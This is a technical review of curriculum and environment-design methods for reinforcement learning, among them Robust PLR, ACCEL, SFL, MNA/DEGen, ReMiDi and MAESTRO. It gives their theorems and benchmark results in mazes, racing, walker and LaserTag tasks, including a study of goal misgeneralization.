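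Suppose the student trains on the curator's levels a fraction $p$ of the time and on random levels otherwise. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the student and both teachers are in equilibrium, the student's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

$$2B(1-p),$$

where $B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half of the training levels are random, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. If all training levels come from the curator, the bound is zero and the student plays a minimax-regret policy.

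Random levels weaken the guarantee because they can favour a mediocre policy that suits ordinary levels. In an example adapted from Jiang and colleagues' proof, there are two special levels and very many ordinary ones. Policy A earns 1 on the first special level and nothing elsewhere, while policy C earns 0.52 on the first special level, nothing on the second and 0.26 on every ordinary level. Policies B and D are the same as A and C, respectively, but with the two special levels swapped. To minimise its largest regret, the student should mix A and B equally, which gives a regret of 0.5 on each special level.

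If the curator shows the two special levels equally often and half of all training levels are random, A and B average about 0.25 in training, and C and D average 0.26. The student therefore prefers C and D, and even an equal mixture of them has a regret of 0.74 on the special levels. Without the random half, A and B would average 0.5 and the student would prefer them.

Robust PLR removes this influence by updating the student's policy only after episodes on replayed levels. The student still plays random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them. If half of all episodes are replays, the student learns from only half of them, but the guarantee is stronger.

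Jiang and colleagues point out that they don't prove that training reaches an equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that the curator maximises true regret, but Robust PLR has to estimate regret and can replay only levels the generator has already produced.

They also tried PAIRED's learned teacher as the generator, together with regret-based replay. This combination, called REPAIRED, has the same guarantee at equilibrium.

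### Results on human-designed mazes and Formula 1 tracks

Jiang and colleagues trained ten students per method for 250 million steps in mazes with at most 25 walls. They tested each student 100 times on each of eight kinds of maze, including the hand-designed Labyrinth and Maze from the PAIRED experiments. For car racing, they trained ten students per method on random tracks and tested them on the same 20 Formula 1 tracks that Mediratta and colleagues later used. These tracks are too complex for the training generator to produce. Driving a full lap earns 1,000 points, minus a small penalty for time.

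| Training | Labyrinth | Maze | Average, 8 mazes | Average, 20 F1 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 341 |
| Minimax teacher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 534 |

The racing results are the clearest evidence that training on less data can help. Robust PLR significantly outperformed PLR there, using the same number of environment steps and half as many policy updates. In the mazes, the difference at 250 million steps was close to the margin of error. It became significant when Robust PLR trained for 500 million steps, which gave it as many updates as PLR and raised its average to 0.7.

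Robust PLR also had a higher average score on the F1 tracks than AttentionAgent, a leading agent for the original racing game, which averaged 477 after more than 400 times as much training. Each agent beat the other on ten tracks, but AttentionAgent's scores varied much more. It scored 835 on Monaco and −192 on the American track, whereas Robust PLR's lowest average on any track was 228. The AttentionAgent figures come from a single trained network, so another training run might do better or worse.

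Two details of the maze experiments probably make the replay methods look better than they are. Jiang and colleagues chose the training settings partly by testing on three of the eight mazes. They also found that the advantage over domain randomisation depends on the generator. With up to 50 walls, random mazes were complex enough that domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes after 500 million steps. A curator helps most when the generator produces useful levels, but only rarely.

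### ACCEL: building on levels that worked

In a large space of possible levels, a random generator may almost never produce a level just beyond the student's ability, and does so even less often as the student improves. When PLR finds a good level, it can't modify it to make new ones. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) therefore added level editing in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, and called the method Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL).

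ACCEL adds an editing step to Robust PLR. After the student trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The student plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. The student may later train on the edited level, and ACCEL can then edit it again.

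In the maze experiments, the process starts from empty rooms. Once the student can cross an empty room, that level has little regret, but adding a wall in the way may raise it. Once the student has learned to get round the wall, an edit that blocks the new route may be worth keeping. The edits are random, but the levels grow more complex because the buffer keeps the edited levels that the student still finds difficult.

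Editing levels depends on similar levels having similar regret. A single edit can break this assumption by moving the goal or closing off the only route, but ACCEL scores every edited level before adding it to the buffer. Small edits can also prevent the student from memorising a route. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of one maze that look alike from the student's starting position, but the student has to go in a different direction in each.

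They trained five maze students per method for 20,000 policy updates, or about 350 million steps. Excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, ACCEL's students solved nearly all the held-out mazes, and robust PLR's solved just under 80%. They also tested these students on random mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than the 15 × 15 grids used in training. ACCEL's students solved 53% of them and robust PLR's solved 25%, while the students of all other methods failed.

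The successful students approximately followed the left-hand rule, which means always keeping a wall on one's left. This rule works in a maze of any size if all its walls are connected, which helps explain the transfer to much larger mazes. It can fail when walls form separate islands, because the agent may circle one of them forever. The 53% success rate therefore shows that the students learned a general method for mazes with connected walls, but it is little evidence of how they would perform in mazes where this method fails.

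The other main test used a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross rough ground, stumps, pits and stairs. In one version, the training levels had no stairs. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten students per method and measured the share of test episodes in which each student completed the course. ALP-GMM is an earlier curriculum method designed for this kind of task.

| Test | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
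|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (never seen in training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extremely challenging levels | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL's advantage over PLR is much larger here than in the mazes, probably because most random terrain is too hard to learn from. On such terrain, a student can learn to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling. In an ablation, starting from simple levels mattered more for the walker than for the maze agent, which supports this explanation. Editing helped in both environments. Even ACCEL's students completed the unfamiliar stairs in only 12% of attempts, so most of their skill did not transfer beyond the obstacles they had practised on.

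ACCEL can produce terrain about as difficult as POET's, an earlier evolutionary method that trains a population of agents, each specialised in its own level. ACCEL trains one generalist on one graphics processor, with less than 0.5% of POET's training steps. On six levels that POET's specialists had solved, nine of ten ACCEL students solved at least one level at least once in 100 attempts, but their success rates were low. The test was harder for ACCEL's students because they faced new terrain of the same type on every attempt, while each POET specialist had practised on one fixed piece of terrain.

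ACCEL also needs a simple level to start from, which isn't always available. Parker-Holder and colleagues give the example of hide-and-seek, where levels that are simple for the agents may be complex to design.

### Learning the right skills for the wrong goal

These transfer tests measure whether a student can still reach the goal in unfamiliar surroundings, but a student can also keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". If the cheese is then placed elsewhere, a mouse that has learned the first rule will still navigate skilfully, but to the empty corner.

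"Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, and a maze with the cheese elsewhere is a *distinguishing level*, because the two goals require different behaviour there. New mazes from the training generator would almost never reveal the problem, since they usually have the cheese in the corner too.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops once average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the proportion of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall. Their theorem shows that such a policy can count as nearly optimal, but not that training will find it.

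They also prove that minimax regret prevents the problem. If a student's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable value, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same space. The student in this theorem sees the whole level, so one policy can play every level optimally, and the smallest achievable value is zero. The student's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, including every distinguishing one. The bound is weaker if the student sees only part of the level.

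The theorem assumes that training can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. The second assumption is hard to satisfy, because a designer who did not anticipate an unusual situation may not have defined the right reward for it.

Regret-based teachers should show rare distinguishing levels more often than domain randomisation does. In these experiments, each batch contains 256 new levels, so if one level in a thousand is distinguishing, such a level appears about every four batches. Domain randomisation uses it once and discards it. Robust PLR keeps it in the buffer for as long as the mouse ignores the cheese, because the level's regret stays high, while levels that the mouse has mastered drop out. ACCEL can also create variants of it by moving the walls and leaving the cheese where it is.

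### At what proportions each method failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments on three grid-world tasks, varying the proportion of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the second task, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in ordinary levels, so the mouse may learn to value them for their own sake. Distinguishing levels have more keys than chests, so collecting all the keys wastes time.

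With domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. Training for longer helped slightly, and in the dish task 0.1% eventually became enough. At lower proportions, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

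In the corner task, all the regret-based methods avoided the problem when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower proportions. The lowest proportion at which a method avoided the problem depended on how it estimated regret. One estimate was similar to MaxMC and used the highest return the student had achieved on the level so far. The other used the best possible return, which the researchers computed exactly with a search algorithm. Robust PLR with the first estimate was the least robust combination. ACCEL with the second largely avoided the problem in all three tasks, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

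A maximin teacher did badly here too. For most training mixes in the corner task, about 80% of the levels in its buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. Its students performed poorly even with the cheese in the corner.

The size of the problem also depends on how prominent the proxy is in the agent's input. In the dish task, the researchers repeated the dish's position in six channels of the mouse's input and gave the cheese only one. When they gave the dish only one channel as well, even domain randomisation was fairly robust. The thresholds are therefore specific to these tasks, and a developer can't use them to work out what proportion of unusual levels another task would need.

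When there were no distinguishing levels at all, Robust PLR had none to amplify. Neither did the standard version of ACCEL, because its edits never moved the cheese. A version that could move the cheese to a random position avoided the problem even then. The designer did not have to specify that the cheese's position was what mattered, but ACCEL's edits had to be able to change it.

Regret-based training failed most clearly in the key task, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the student seldom gets a high return on them by luck. Its best return so far is then well below the best possible, which makes the estimated regret too low. ACCEL was more vulnerable to this error than Robust PLR, probably because its edits create more levels like those with high estimated regret.

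## Kinetix and mazes: when the teacher picks levels the student cannot learn from

In practice, a regret-based teacher can keep replaying levels on which the student makes no progress, even though it should move on once the student has nothing left to gain from a level. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, found signs of this in Kinetix, a large family of simulated physics tasks that Michael Matthews and colleagues released in 2024.

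Each Kinetix level is a two-dimensional scene of polygons and circles, some connected by joints. The student controls motors in the joints and thrusters on the shapes, and must make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. A random generator supplies training levels, and people designed a separate set for testing. Small levels have up to 7 shapes, 1 joint and 1 thruster. Medium levels have up to 9 shapes, 2 joints and 2 thrusters, and Large levels have up to 16 shapes, 6 joints and 2 thrusters.

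Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained students with PLR for two billion steps, using five seeds. The students did worse as the levels got larger. In Large levels, positive value loss stayed high even though the students seldom solved the levels they replayed. The paper describes positive value loss as PLR's replay score, but its table of settings lists MaxMC, so these high values may not have determined which levels were replayed.

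One possible explanation is that the score is an inaccurate estimate of regret. The regret may also be real but impossible to remove, or the student may have lost some of its ability to learn.

### What the usual scores track

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked both of PLR's usual scores in JaxNav, a simulation of wheeled robots that navigate to a goal using laser distance readings. Using their best student trained with PLR and MaxMC, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. They then ran the student on these levels again and compared the scores with the success rates.

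If success is worth about 1 and failure 0, regret on a solvable level is about $1-p$, where $p$ is the success rate. A good estimate of regret should therefore fall as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. Positive value loss tended to be a little higher on levels the student sometimes solved, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's value predictions, which both scores use, are poor because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

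These correlations are weak and come from one trained network in one environment. They show that a high score can be a poor guide to regret, but not that PLR always favours mastered levels.

### Choosing levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimate with *learnability*, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate on a level. Successful attempts give the student something to reinforce, and $1-p$ is how much the success rate can still rise. AlphaStar's main exploiters used the same formula to choose opponents, with $p$ as the win rate.

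| Success rate | Learnability | Regret, if the level is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two measures differ most on levels that the student nearly always fails. Regret ranks these highest, but a student that never reaches the goal gets no reward to learn from. Learnability ranks them lowest, so the teacher doesn't need to identify unsolvable levels. But a solvable level that is slightly too hard for the student gets the same score as a maze with a walled-off goal. A small sample makes this worse, because a level with a true success rate of 0.1 has a 59% chance of five failures in five attempts.

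Rutherford and colleagues call their method Sampling for Learnability (SFL). With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and let the student play each for 2,000 steps without learning.
2. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
3. Train the student for 50 rounds of 256 levels, half from this set and half newly generated.
4. Start again with the improved student.

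SFL needs many extra episodes, but these take little time in a simulator that runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor. In JaxNav with one robot, Robust PLR was 80% slower than SFL. SFL is limited to deterministic tasks that end in either success or failure. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the student's returns over repeated attempts at a level.

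### Testing students on their own worst levels

Earlier studies mostly tested students on a few hand-designed levels, which don't show how a student does in its worst cases. Rutherford and colleagues instead draw 10,000 random solvable levels and have each student attempt every level ten times. They then rerun each student on the $\alpha$% of levels where it did worst and report only the success rate from the rerun. This measure is the conditional value at risk that Pinto and colleagues aimed to improve with RARL, applied to success rates.

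The second run corrects for bad luck in the first. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of success on every level and attempts each of 10,000 levels ten times. By chance, its success rate on the worst 1% of levels will be just under 60%. When it plays those levels again, the rate will return to about 90%.

In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success rates over the whole sample, but SFL's students did better on their worst levels over a wide range of $\alpha$. In mazes, most methods performed about equally on hand-designed tests, but SFL was significantly better on the worst levels. SFL also did best in JaxNav with several robots, where none of the regret-based methods beat domain randomisation.

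Rutherford and colleagues also tried a teacher that scored only levels known to be solvable, using $1-p$, which is close to true regret. It matched SFL in JaxNav with one robot. This suggests that regret was a reasonable target there and that poor estimates of it limited PLR. When they applied the same score to all random levels, the teacher favoured unsolvable ones and the students did badly.

This test is stricter than a handful of hand-designed mazes but weaker than a search by a fresh adversary, because it only covers levels the generator happens to produce. If one level in 100,000 has the cheese away from the corner, as in some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no such level.

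### Estimating regret from missed opportunities

Another response is to keep regret as the target and estimate it better. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes an estimate called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). The student usually does worse on difficult levels than it predicted, but positive value loss does not count these shortfalls.

In a deterministic environment, a student can reach a state again by repeating the moves that led there. The best achievable return is therefore at least the reward collected on the way to that state plus what the student's policy would earn from there. If a student gets close to the goal and then takes a wrong turn, the difference between the return it could expect before the turn and the return it finally gets is a sign of regret.

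Let $G_t^{(k)}$ be the reward over the $k$ steps after step $t$, plus the student's predicted return from the state it reaches, with the usual discounting. The estimate over $n$ steps is

$$\max_{0 \le k \le n} G_t^{(k)} - G_t^{(n)}.$$

MNA takes a weighted average of this over different values of $n$, and then averages over all the steps in the episode.

In the three-step episode used earlier to compare PLR's scores, the student predicts returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and its best return on the level so far is 0.8. If MNA puts all its weight on the full episode, it gives 0.1 when the student succeeds and 0.9 when it fails. Positive value loss gives 0.27 on success and 0 on failure, and MaxMC gives 0.23 in both cases.

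The value of 0.9 is too high if 0.8 is the best achievable return, because the student's last prediction was too optimistic. Similar errors could give unsolvable levels high scores, so MNA sets the score to zero on any level the student has never solved. Like learnability, it therefore ignores solvable levels that the student cannot yet solve.

### Finding useful levels in larger environments

A better score doesn't help if the generator almost never produces a useful level. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) paired each grid world with an instruction, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most random pairs were impossible, for example because the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the grid. Students trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems. Versions of Robust PLR and ACCEL that chose instructions and levels together did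 far better, and ACCEL usually beat Robust PLR on the worst problems.

A teacher can also lead the student to difficult levels through easier ones. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges levels in a graph with arrows from easier levels to harder ones, for example from a maze to the same maze with one more wall. Its method, PATH, follows random paths through this graph and moves on to a harder level only when the student's average return reaches a threshold. If the student fails for too long, PATH abandons that path and starts another.

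Later in training, PATH trains the student more on levels with high positive value loss and explores several harder versions of the levels the student masters. Liu and Chen report better robustness and generalisation than earlier curriculum methods in mazes and on the two-legged walker. PATH assumes that mastering one level makes the next one quick to learn, and its later phase still uses positive value loss, which Rutherford and colleagues found unreliable.

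A learned teacher could build useful levels directly, but PAIRED's teacher gets its reward only after finishing a level. The paper that introduced MNA also proposes Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), in which the teacher fills in each part of the maze only when it comes into the student's view. Because MNA is an average over steps, the teacher can receive part of its reward after each addition. The teacher also avoids placing walls that the student never sees, which would only add noise to the teacher's training.

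The researchers tested students on eight hand-designed mazes, with eight training runs per method. In the harder version, a locked door blocks the way to the goal and the student has to find the key. The table gives average success rates by the size of the training mazes:

| Training | No key, 13 × 13 | Key, 13 × 13 | Key, 17 × 17 | Key, 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | not tested | not tested |
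| SFL | 88% | 68% | not tested | not tested |
| PLR with positive value loss | 75% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | not tested | not tested |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |

In the smallest key mazes, changing only the score raised PLR's success rate from 29% to 84%, well above SFL's. DEGen also depended on the new score. With MaxMC or positive value loss, it did no better than domain randomisation.

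DEGen clearly outperforms PLR only in 21 × 21 mazes. The two perform similarly at 17 × 17, where PLR would be the more practical choice because DEGen takes about four times as long to train. Students in 13 × 13 mazes had twice as many updates as those in larger mazes, so size alone may not explain why PLR's and ACCEL's results drop between 13 × 13 and 17 × 17.

MNA wasn't better everywhere. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, ACCEL solved 51% of the test levels with MaxMC and 21% with MNA. DEGen solved 49% and SFL 2%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the solvable ones are probably hard. The researchers suggest that MaxMC works better when the levels that could score above zero are already difficult.

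### Regret that no student can remove

A teacher that measures regret exactly can still choose levels the student cannot learn from. Suppose a corridor splits into two arms and the goal is hidden in one of them, giving two levels that look identical to the student. An agent that knew the level would always earn 1, so the best achievable return is 1 on both. A student that goes left with probability $q$ has regret $1-q$ if the goal is on the left and $q$ if it is on the right. The student minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing each arm with equal probability, and its regret then stays at 0.5 on both levels however long it trains.

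The teacher may also have ordinary mazes to choose from, on which the student's regret is 0.3 but could fall to zero with practice. A teacher that maximises regret will still always choose the hidden-goal mazes, where regret is 0.5. The student already does as well as it can on those, so it stops improving. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls this *regret stagnation*. Under minimax regret, this student scores the same as one that solves every ordinary maze, because the largest regret is 0.5 for both.

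Learnability has the same weakness. A student that guesses between the two arms succeeds half the time, so these levels get the highest possible score, 0.25. SFL would keep choosing them, although the random half of its training would still include other mazes. The problem arises because the student sees only part of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee against wrong goals avoids this problem by assuming the student sees the whole level.

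Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*. In the example, it works like this:

1. Solve the ordinary regret game. The teacher shows the two hidden-goal levels, and the student learns to guess.
2. Fix what the student does in every situation that can arise in those levels, where a situation includes everything the student has seen and done so far.
3. Remove those levels from the teacher's choices and solve the game again. The student can change its behaviour only in other situations, and its regret in the mazes falls from 0.3 to 0.
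4. Continue until the teacher has used every level.

They prove that the final policy still minimises the largest regret. No round increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. However, fixing behaviour can limit later improvement, because if a remaining level starts out looking like a removed one, the student has to act as before until it can tell them apart.

The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this with a series of PLR buffers. After a fixed amount of training, it starts a new buffer and rejects levels that the student can't distinguish from earlier ones. It then updates the student only on the parts of each episode that differ from the earlier levels.

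In one test, the student has to pick the correct lever out of 64, earning 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Some levels show the answer, while others hide it and multiply the reward by ten. Guessing gives a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, but regret can't exceed 2 when it is visible. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on levels that hid the answer, and its student failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's student always picked the correct lever when the answer was visible. When it was hidden, both students were right about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate.

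They also trained four simulated robots to walk, mixing in levels that rewarded or punished an arbitrary action the robot couldn't identify. ReMiDi's average returns on walking ranged from 193 to 344, compared with −50 to 126 for Robust PLR.

Beukman and colleagues built these environments to contain regret that no student could remove. They acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because rough estimates of regret make it less likely, so better estimates could make it more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in earlier levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their experiments, but doing so would often be impractical elsewhere.

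### A guarantee of convergence

The minimax-regret guarantees apply only once training reaches an equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Nathan Monette and colleagues (2025) prove that training converges for a modified game. They assume the game is zero-sum, with an objective that is nonconvex for the student but strongly concave for the teacher. Strong concavity means that the objective curves downwards in every direction as the teacher's choices vary, so the teacher has a single best response that shifts gradually as the student changes.

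The plain regret game doesn't meet this condition. With a fixed set of levels, the teacher's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it assigns to them, so a tiny change in the student can make the teacher switch abruptly from one level to another. Adding an entropy bonus gives the payoff the curvature it lacks.

The student's side of the problem is nonconvex, so convergence in such games generally means reaching a point where small changes no longer help, and the policy there may still be poor. A teacher that selects levels by learnability violates the zero-sum assumption, because its payoff isn't the student's loss. Convergence also wouldn't prevent regret stagnation, since the student facing the hidden goal has already converged.

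### When the student loses its ability to learn

A neural network can also become worse at learning during long training, whatever levels it trains on. Obando-Ceron and colleagues looked for signs of this in their PLR students. Network weights grew at every level size, but most in Large levels. In Large levels, the students' value predictions also became least accurate at ranking states by the returns that followed, and their internal representations of different states became more alike.

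Students trained with PLR earned higher returns than those trained with domain randomisation, but they had more similar representations and ranked states less accurately. These are correlations, so weight growth might make students perform badly, or difficult levels could cause both the weight growth and the poor performance.

To test whether stabilising the student helps, Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept the replay rule, the basic architecture and the number of environment steps the same, and changed how the student learns its value function. They tried several changes and selected two:

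- *Weight clipping* sets a limit on the size of each weight in the value network. After every update, any weight beyond the limit moves back to it.
- *Categorical value prediction* makes the network assign probabilities to 51 ranges of return instead of predicting a single number. With the usual squared error, a prediction that is off by 10 produces ten times the training signal of one that is off by 1. The categorical version limits the signal to each output, however large the error is.

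Together, clipping and categorical prediction improved returns and the share of test levels solved at all three sizes. On Large levels, clipping alone produced most of the gain, and adding categorical prediction didn't consistently improve on it. The combination also helped students trained with SFL, ACCEL and domain randomisation. Domain randomisation doesn't adapt to the student, so the problem isn't specific to adaptive teachers.

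In longer runs of five billion steps on Small levels, the original students' returns fell after the first two billion, while the stabilised students kept improving. In another experiment, students trained on Small levels, then Medium, then Small again. The stabilised students kept more of their gains on Medium test levels.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues changed only the student's learning method, so they can credit the two changes with the better performance, at least in Kinetix with PPO, the learning algorithm they used. It is less clear why the changes work. In Small and Medium levels, the stabilised students earned higher returns even though their representations ended up less varied by one measure, so more varied representations can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also don't claim that weight growth causes poor performance or that adaptive replay damages the student.

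Stabilising the student also changed its curriculum, although the replay rule stayed the same. Positive value loss fell at all three level sizes because it depends on the student's predictions. Learnability rose in Medium levels but fell late in training in Large ones, so better performance didn't simply come from replaying more learnable levels.

The gains in Large levels show that the original problem was at least partly due to how the student learned. Obando-Ceron and colleagues didn't measure how much of the remaining regret was impossible to remove, so the other two explanations may also apply. They tested the students on random and human-designed levels, but didn't report results on each student's worst levels or train a new teacher to find levels that defeat the stabilised students.

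## MAESTRO: choosing the opponent and the level together

In a two-player game, a level's difficulty depends on the opponent. An empty field may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be harder against one that defends. AlphaStar's league adapted the opponents to the student, and Robust PLR adapts the levels. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan et al., 2023) proposed a teacher for two-player zero-sum games that chooses both together. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment Design Strategist for Open-Ended Learning.

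### Why separate choices miss the worst pair

Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three co-players and four levels. The table gives the student's regret for each pair.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Co-player B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Co-player C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
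| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that picks the level and the co-player separately, each by highest average regret, chooses level 3 and co-player C. The student's regret on that pair is 0.4. A teacher that compares all twelve pairs finds co-player A on level 1, where regret is 0.6. The first teacher misses this pair because level 1 and co-player A both tie for the lowest average.

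The same thing happened with trained students. In both of their test games, Samvelyan and colleagues estimated a student's regret on 16 random levels against every co-player from its training. Choosing the level and the co-player separately, each by its average regret, did not find the pair with the highest regret in either game.

To define regret here, they extend the underspecified environment of Dennis and colleagues to several players. The result is an *underspecified partially observable stochastic game*, which is a Markov game with free parameters $\theta$ in which each player sees only part of the state. If $V^\theta(\pi,\pi')$ is the student's expected return on level $\theta$ when it plays $\pi$ and the co-player plays $\pi'$, the student should minimise its largest regret over all pairs:

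$$\min_\pi \; \max_{\theta,\,\pi'} \left( \max_{\pi^*} V^\theta(\pi^*,\pi') - V^\theta(\pi,\pi') \right).$$

The first term is the best result anyone could get on that level against that particular co-player.

### A separate buffer for each past self

MAESTRO's co-players are frozen copies of the student from earlier in training. Each has its own buffer of up to 1,000 levels on which the student's estimated regret against it was high. Training repeats these steps:

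1. Choose a co-player from the population.
2. With probability one half, replay a level from that co-player's buffer. Otherwise, generate a random level.
3. Play an episode, and update the student only if the level came from the buffer, as in Robust PLR.
4. Estimate the student's regret and update the co-player's buffer.
5. After many episodes, add a frozen copy of the student to the population, with an empty buffer.

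MAESTRO freezes its co-players and scores levels separately for each one, so a change in the opponent can't make a stored score out of date. That would happen if self-play were combined with a single level buffer, because in self-play the opponent changes whenever the student does. For example, a maze may have scored highly because the opponent used to wait in ambush at one corner. If the current opponent no longer does this, the score is out of date even if the student hasn't improved. The student still changes in MAESTRO, so replay also uses PLR's staleness term.

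In step 1, MAESTRO finds the highest-regret level in each co-player's buffer and favours the co-player whose level has the most regret. Every co-player has a probability of at least $\lambda/N$ of being chosen, where $N$ is the population size. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$, so with five co-players the favoured one gets 92% of the episodes and the others get 2% each. On a single fixed level, the method reduces to a form of prioritised fictitious self-play that uses regret instead of win rates.

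Samvelyan and colleagues tested this selection rule by replacing it with two alternatives, a uniformly random choice of co-player and AlphaStar's win-rate rule. Students trained with the original rule learned faster and were more robust than those trained with either alternative.

### What the equilibrium theorem covers

The main theorem concerns a modified game in which the co-player knows the level and the student doesn't. In a laser-tag maze, for instance, the co-player would know where every wall is, while the student would see only its immediate surroundings. The usual solution to a game with private information is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as it can given what it knows and the probabilities of what it doesn't know. According to Samvelyan and colleagues' theorem, if MAESTRO reaches equilibrium, the student plays its part of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium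 of the modified game, with levels drawn from a distribution that maximises the student's regret.

MAESTRO derives a stronger result for games in which both players see everything. In these games the co-player has no advantage, and the student can treat each level as a separate game. At equilibrium, the student plays a Nash equilibrium strategy on every level that the teacher still uses. The result doesn't cover levels that the teacher has stopped showing, and it doesn't apply to either game in the experiments, because players there see only part of the level.

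Samvelyan and colleagues don't prove that training reaches an equilibrium, and they list the conditions for convergence as an open question. The theorem also assumes that the teacher can choose any co-player policy, but in MAESTRO the co-players are past students, which see no more of the level than the current student does and never trained to beat that student.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the co-player causing the most regret is a best response to the student, but these can be different opponents. Suppose a cautious plan always draws, while a risky plan wins 10 points against a careless opponent and loses 1 point against a careful one. The cautious plan is the equilibrium strategy, but its regret against the careless opponent is 10, whereas the risky plan's largest regret is 1. To minimise its largest regret, the student must choose the risky plan ten times out of eleven,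 and a careful opponent then wins an average of 0.91 points per game. So a student that minimises regret over co-players can be more exploitable than one that plays for the best guaranteed result.

### LaserTag and car racing

LaserTag is a grid game in which two agents try to hit each other with a light beam. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 area in front of it and can turn, move forward, shoot or wait. When one agent hits the other, it gains 1 point, the other loses 1 point, and the episode ends. The generator produced grids from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 tiles, with walls on up to half of the tiles.

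In MultiCarRacing, two cars drive a lap and can push or block each other. The first car to reach each piece of track earns twice as many points as the second. The game isn't strictly zero-sum, because both cars earn points by driving well. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, even at equilibrium.

The six comparison methods paired each of two ways of choosing levels (domain randomisation and Robust PLR) with each of three ways of choosing opponents (self-play, fictitious self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play). Samvelyan and colleagues trained ten students per method in LaserTag and five in racing. They played every student of one method against every student of another, with five episodes per level, on 13 hand-designed LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks (20 in the paper's description of the game). Each pair of methods was therefore compared over 6,500 LaserTag episodes and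 2,625 races.

MAESTRO had the highest average return in both tournaments. In LaserTag, the self-play methods led early on, when they were updating their policies more often, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In racing, it beat each of the six methods and spent less time off the track. Robust PLR did better than domain randomisation there, so choosing levels helped even without matching opponents to them.

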